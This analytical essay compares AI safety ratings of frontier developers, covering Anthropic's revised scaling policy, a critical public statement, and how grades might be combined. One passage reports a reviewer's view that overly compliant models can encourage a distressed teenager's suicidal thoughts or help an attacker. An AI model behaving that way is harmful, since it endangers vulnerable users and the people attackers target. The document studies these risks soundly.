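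Anthropic's main reason is that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI reports another reason. The old policy discouraged Anthropic from being honest about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

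Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. GovAI's researchers at first viewed the change negatively but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still see a drawback, because releasing a model in breach of a public promise would have attracted intense scrutiny, while admitting in a report that the risk is too high probably will not. Anthropic also still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

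The honesty argument is a reasonable defence of the new text, but it does not excuse Anthropic for letting people believe for years that the old promise was firmer than it was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a different complaint in the institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*. She argues that Anthropic's policy has focused since its first version on possible catastrophes and neglected harms from today's chatbots. People have misused Claude for fraud schemes and, more recently, to steal Mexican government data. Anthropic says in the policy that it covers such matters in other documents, including its rules for users. Even a firm promise to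 pause would have given readers who share Khlaaf's priorities little evidence of whether Anthropic is safe.

### Weaker promises at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reports that four companies have weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated. According to the institute's conclusion, this troubled the reviewers most.

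One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Anthropic's rewrite cannot have prompted OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, ten months earlier. But Anthropic's broader exception is older than OpenAI's framework and may have set an example. The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes, but its recommendations to OpenAI and Meta do not mention pausing.

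By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None defined what would trigger or end a pause.

The retreat had little visible effect on Anthropic's grades. The company still got the highest grade for Safety Frameworks, and its overall score fell by only 0.01 from the previous edition. Its grade for Existential Safety rose from a D to a D+.

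Averaging partly explains this. If every reviewer had marked Anthropic down by a whole letter for Safety Frameworks, its overall score would have dropped by a sixth of a point to 2.49, which is still a C+ and still first place. Only a fall to about an F in that domain would have put OpenAI ahead. The ranking was even less likely to change because Anthropic's closest rivals had weakened their promises too.

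### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, whose tests the Index uses in Current Harms, organised the declaration. *The MisAnthropic Statement* alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

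In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reported the organisers' claims that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's published policies largely support the charge about pausing. But the signers' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair to the February change, because Anthropic announced the new version, published it in full and explained its reasons. Several of the Index's reviewers had made almost the same criticism about racing months earlier.

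The lobbying charge is less consistent with the Index, whose reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy. Their evidence ended on 3 June, so later events may explain some of the difference. In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were angry about a leaked bill from Anthropic, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill.

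The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to share a standard of AI safety. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence that people distrust Anthropic's power and self-presentation than that its safety practices have any particular failing.

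Of the seven reviewers on the Index's Summer 2026 panel, only David Krueger is among the roughly 90 names on the list published with the statement, though others may have signed later. Three senior figures at the Future of Life Institute also signed: Tegmark, chief executive Anthony Aguirre and head of government affairs Jason Van Beek. Some leaders of the organisation that publishes Anthropic's first-place ranking therefore say the company is not safe. Krueger's grades for Anthropic are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can compare them with the statement he signed.

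On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay would last six weeks and was meant to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

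The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back a product even when no binding promise requires it. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still pause whenever it chose. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and Anthropic alone decides when this delay ends.

### Safest of nine and still not safe

The ranking and the statement are mostly compatible, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe enough. The Future of Life Institute writes of its own results that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, with a score of only 34 per cent.

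Anthropic received a D+ for Existential Safety. That is more than a whole letter below a B, the grade the Index gives to a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe. Citing Anthropic's first place as proof that it is safe therefore contradicts the Index.

The statement also does not prove that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI. Its introduction describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic for portraying itself as a safety company. The Index's evidence supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, at least on the practices that reviewers graded, but not the claim that it is safe.

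People still disagree over whether a careful company should be building the most advanced AI at all. Anthropic argues that the world is safer with a responsible developer at the front. If so, its high rank is a reason to want it to stay there. The statement's signers reject the attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good". If Anthropic's work mainly speeds up its rivals, its better safeguards may not make up for the added danger.

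The ranking cannot settle this, because none of the 37 indicators directly measures how much a company accelerates the race. The institute also mainly includes developers that have released some of the most capable models and are still investing in new ones, though it kept DeepSeek for one more edition after the company fell out of the top ten. A company that stopped building advanced AI for the sake of safety would therefore eventually drop out of the Index instead of coming first.

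## Where the ratings disagree, and the case for and against one grade

Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's study and on AI Lab Watch, but the three company ratings differ below first place. Only five companies appear in all three. The table gives each company's score and its rank among the five.

| Company | Index, Winter 2025 | SaferAI, twelve-company study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
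| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *d* as the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* as the number of companies, the formula is:

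1 - 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² - 1))

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same ranks in the Index and in SaferAI's study. Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place and Meta by two, so the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The rank correlation is 1 - 36/120 = 0.70.

Five companies are too few to prove much, even though the agreement looks fairly good. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 would match SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in score. If Meta had scored 0.08 points more in the Index, it would have passed xAI and the correlation would have been 0.90.

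Across the same five companies, AI Lab Watch's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the Index and 0.70 with SaferAI's ratings. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition of the Index is closer in date to AI Lab Watch's scores and adds DeepSeek, which came last in both. Across these six companies, the correlation between that edition and AI Lab Watch is 0.89.

The five companies make ten pairs, and all three raters agree on which company ranks higher in seven of them. In each of the other three pairs, a different rater disagrees with the other two, and it scores the two companies fairly close together. Only AI Lab Watch has Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, by four percentage points. Only the Index has xAI ahead of Meta, by 0.07 points on its four-point scale. Only SaferAI has Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by one percentage point.

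### Meta and Google DeepMind

The last of these is the most striking, because the other two raters put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind scored 0.98 points higher than Meta in the Index and four times as high on AI Lab Watch.

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas the other raters also count research and the reports released with models. Meta's framework commits the company to more risk modelling and describes in more detail how it will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on words such as "may". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings measure different things and so complement each other.

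This explains only part of the disagreement. One of the Index's six domains, Safety Frameworks, covers the same kind of document using criteria that SaferAI developed. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+. Those grades are at least 0.6 points apart, so reviewers using SaferAI's criteria clearly preferred Google DeepMind's framework, which SaferAI itself scored slightly lower than Meta's.

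Different priorities could explain the order. Google DeepMind beat Meta by seven points on SaferAI's treatment dimension, which covers safeguards, and trailed it by one, six and three points on the other dimensions. It would lead overall if treatment counted for more than about a third of the total instead of a quarter. The Index's reviewers can choose their own weights within a domain, and some may care most about safeguards. But priorities alone do not easily explain why two frameworks that SaferAI scored almost equally received grades a whole letter apart.

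### Shared evidence

The raters agree partly because they share criteria and evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and, for the Summer 2026 edition, also drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. In Existential Safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers and missing companies. If indicators within a domain have equal weight, these borrowed parts make up 1/6 + 1/24, or about 21 per cent, of the overall score.

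Borrowing from SaferAI saves the institute work, and the institute's own reviewers still do the grading. But if SaferAI overlooked a commitment, a company could lose credit in both ratings, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

However, the borrowed criteria did not cause the correlation of 0.70. Removing the whole Safety Frameworks domain would have left both the order of the five companies in Winter 2025 and the correlation unchanged.

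All three ratings rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that does careful work in private would do badly in each. People worried about extreme risks from AI designed all three. Anthropic's three first places are therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Investors have a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined why six major rating agencies disagreed about the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average in another's ratings.

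Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of about 0.99. Berg and colleagues say this is because creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and because companies report their finances by mature common standards. ESG and AI safety lack both a clear definition and mature common reporting standards.

The study divides disagreement into three parts:

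- **Scope:** the raters cover different subjects. One includes lobbying and another leaves it out.
- **Measurement:** they cover the same subject but assess it differently. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Weight:** they give the same subject different importance in the total.

To separate the three, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety, and calculated each agency's score for every company in every category it covered. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings. These estimates accounted for 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Finally, they compared each pair of agencies, first on the categories that only one of them covered, then on shared categories with identical weights, and attributed the remaining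 disagreement to differences in weight.

Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 and weight for only 6. The results were similar with a different set of categories and with data from 2017.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for AI companies, because a regression on five companies would be meaningless. But the three disputed pairs can be sorted the same way.

The order of xAI and Meta in the Winter 2025 Index depends on the weight given to Information Sharing, xAI's best domain. That domain makes up about 17 per cent of the Index, while the closest category on AI Lab Watch has a weight of 8 per cent. If the Index had used 8 per cent, xAI would have scored 1.06 and Meta between 1.11 and 1.14. The weight affects their order only because the two companies were almost tied.

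Much of the disagreement over OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from what each rating covers. AI Lab Watch gives a lot of credit for safety research, where Google DeepMind did better than OpenAI, while SaferAI gives no credit for it.

The ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind differ in both scope and measurement. The Safety Frameworks domain accounted for between 10 and 24 per cent of Google DeepMind's lead in the Winter 2025 Index, and the rest came from domains that SaferAI mostly does not cover. The Index and SaferAI also reach opposite verdicts on the two companies' frameworks. This is a difference in measurement, so changing the scope of either rating would not remove it.

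Ratings can also use the same label for different things. Google DeepMind had the lowest governance score of the five in SaferAI's study, 12 per cent, but was third of the five in the Index's Governance and Accountability domain. SaferAI looked at who makes and checks decisions under the framework, while most of the Index's domain is about whistleblowing.

Raters will probably keep measuring safety differently while the field lacks settled standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), companies' frameworks often don't explicitly state how they define risk or why they chose particular thresholds. Raters have to fill those gaps themselves, and two careful raters may fill them differently.

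Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. It may also have raised Google DeepMind's grades, if reviewers impressed by its research read its framework more generously. SaferAI reduced this risk by having different researchers score governance and the other three dimensions. Only the institute could test for the effect in its own grades, because outsiders can't see how each reviewer graded.

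When ratings disagree, companies get mixed signals about what to improve. Google DeepMind can raise its SaferAI score by changing "may" to "will" and its AI Lab Watch score by publishing more research. But forcing all raters to use one method could be worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They find that ESG ratings contain some useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. AI safety raters have no comparable outcome to check their scores against.

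### The case for one mixed grade

The best argument for giving a company one grade for present harms and catastrophic risk is that the same people make decisions about both. Executives who ignore staff warnings about a violent user may also ignore warnings about a dangerous model. Nobody has a track record of preventing AI catastrophes, so a company's treatment of present harms may be the closest available substitute.

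The two kinds of risk may also share technical causes. One of the Index's Summer 2026 reviewers argued that suicides, psychosis and cyberattacks are cases where efforts to make models do what people want may be "working 'too well'". A model that goes along with users too readily can encourage a distressed teenager's suicidal thoughts or help an attacker.

If these arguments are right, companies that do well on one kind of risk should usually do well on the other. In the Summer 2026 edition, the rank correlation between Current Harms and the average of the three catastrophic-risk domains, based on the published letter grades, is 0.74 across all nine companies. Almost all of that correlation comes from the three leaders, which do better than most of the others on both, and among the remaining six it is only 0.06. These figures are rough, since every F counts as zero and several companies are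 tied. Still, they suggest that outside the top three, a company's record on present harms does little to predict its preparation for catastrophe.

A single grade also gets attention. The OECD and Joint Research Centre's handbook on composite indicators acknowledges that the public finds one figure easier to follow than many separate ones. Few people would read six domain grades for nine companies.

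The handbook also warns that a combined grade can hide a serious failing in one area. In Winter 2025, for example, xAI got a D overall despite an F for Current Harms. The people who benefit most from a simple grade are also the least likely to look up the domain grades behind it. A combined grade is therefore a reasonable summary of how a company is run, but a poor warning about any particular danger.

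### Rating catastrophic risk alone

Victims, courts, regulators and journalists already pursue companies over present harms, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Specialist raters can therefore add most by assessing catastrophic risk, where the usual forms of accountability are weakest. Stelling and colleagues add that the expected rewards of advanced AI may push companies to put speed before safety, which is another reason to check their preparations early.

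A narrow rating can also be more detailed. SaferAI published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The Index's reviewers give each company one letter grade for the same subject. A narrow rating also prevents a good score on present harms from making up for a bad one on catastrophic risk, or the reverse.

The weakness of such a rating is its evidence, which is mostly promises and tests of ability. Raters may also focus on only a few familiar dangers, a fault that one of the Index's reviewers found in companies' own risk assessments. The reviewer called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

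The label matters too. SaferAI accurately presents its scores as ratings of frameworks. If it called them safety grades, a parent could reasonably ask why the Grok images had not lowered xAI's score.

### Putting present harms first

People who would put present harms first can point to identifiable victims and evidence that others can check. Others will soon correct a rater who wrongly says a model refuses abusive requests, while an overrated plan for superintelligence might go unchallenged for years. A company's failure to control its current products is also a good reason to doubt that it could control more powerful ones.

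Raters could act on this without ignoring catastrophic risk. For example, they could fail any company that gets an F for Current Harms. In Winter 2025 this rule would have lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F, a few weeks before the image scandal. In Summer 2026 it would have changed no overall grades, because the two companies that failed Current Harms, xAI and Mistral, had already failed overall.

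Giving present harms most of the weight is harder to defend. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would then probably overtake Meta, although neither has published any tests for dangerous abilities. More seriously, a rating based on past harm can fall only after people have been hurt. That delay is tolerable when a company can correct the harm, but not when the first incident could kill thousands of people.

### Publishing two grades

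With two grades, raters would not have to weigh one risk against the other. The table shows how the Summer 2026 results would look under this system. The catastrophic-risk grade is the average of Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Where the published figures are consistent with two letter grades, the table gives both. The last column is each company's lowest grade in any of the six domains.

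| Company | Published overall grade | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C or C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C or C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D or D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- or F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- or F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

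Separate grades for present harms and catastrophic risk would add the most information for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Both are middling on present harms and very weak on catastrophic risk, but their overall D- suggests that they are poor at everything. OpenAI's two grades are close to each other, as are Mistral's, so separating them would change little.

Giving each company two grades would also cause problems. The institute would have to decide what to do with two domains, Information Sharing and Governance and Accountability, which concern both kinds of risk and make up a third of the current score. The table leaves them out, and so omits most of the evidence about how a company treats its staff and the public. Journalists might report only the worse grade, as some already do with Existential Safety. Each grade could still be an average that hides a low score. Anthropic's C or C+ for catastrophic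 risk, for example, includes a D+ for Existential Safety.

Even so, two grades seem better than one for most readers. A school and a government official worried about loss of control need different information, and a combined grade serves neither well. The institute could publish governance and openness as a third grade, or keep the overall grade and print the two separate grades beside it. Either would take little extra work, since it already has the domain scores.

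### Grading by the worst domain

A stricter way to stop high grades in some domains from offsetting low grades in others is to give each company the grade of its worst domain, on the principle that safeguards in one domain do not make up for gaps in another. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+ in Summer 2026, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

Existential Safety determines the grades of the top three companies and of Meta, whose only F is in that domain. The other five companies have an F there and in at least one other domain. Every company's worst grade is therefore its Existential Safety grade, so under this rule that domain's four indicators would determine every overall grade and the other 33 would make no difference.

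A rule meant to stop companies from hiding their failings would therefore obscure most of the differences between them. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, despite an overall score four times as high. xAI could fix every fault in its image tools and still get an F. The domain with the harshest standards would also have the most influence on the grade. A B in Existential Safety requires a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe. That may be the right standard, but nobody knows whether it is as hard to meet as the standard for a B in watermarking and privacy.

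The results over time would also be odd. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have improved from a D to a D+ between the last two editions, while reviewers were criticising them for weakening their promises to pause.

A geometric mean penalises low scores less severely than the worst-domain rule, but it multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. If an F counts as zero, six of the nine companies would score zero. The institute could avoid this by using its exact domain scores, many of which are above zero even where the letter is an F. The top three companies' scores would change only slightly. Using the published letters, Anthropic's would fall from 2.55 to 2.45, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.05 and Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 1.87.

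A milder rule would cap a company's overall grade at one full letter above its worst domain grade. In Winter 2025 this would have lowered Anthropic and OpenAI from a C+ to a C, because both had a D for Existential Safety. In Summer 2026 only Meta would have dropped, from a D+ to a D. All six domains would still count, but no company could fully make up for a very weak one. The one-letter limit would be arbitrary, though no more so than weighting the domains equally.

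The OECD handbook recommends that raters test how much their results depend on the rule they choose. The rater changes one choice at a time, such as the indicators, the weights or the way of averaging, and reports how far each rank moves. The institute's reports include no such test, but readers can do a simple version for Summer 2026. Dropping any one of the six domains leaves the top four companies in the same order. Lower down, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could swap places, and xAI might pass both if Current Harms were dropped.

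Changing the weights affects Meta more, since it could fall from fourth to sixth if present harms made up half the score. Publishing "fourth to sixth" beside Meta's grade would show readers how much its rank depends on the rater's choices. Anthropic's entry would be "first", or joint first with OpenAI under the worst-domain rule.
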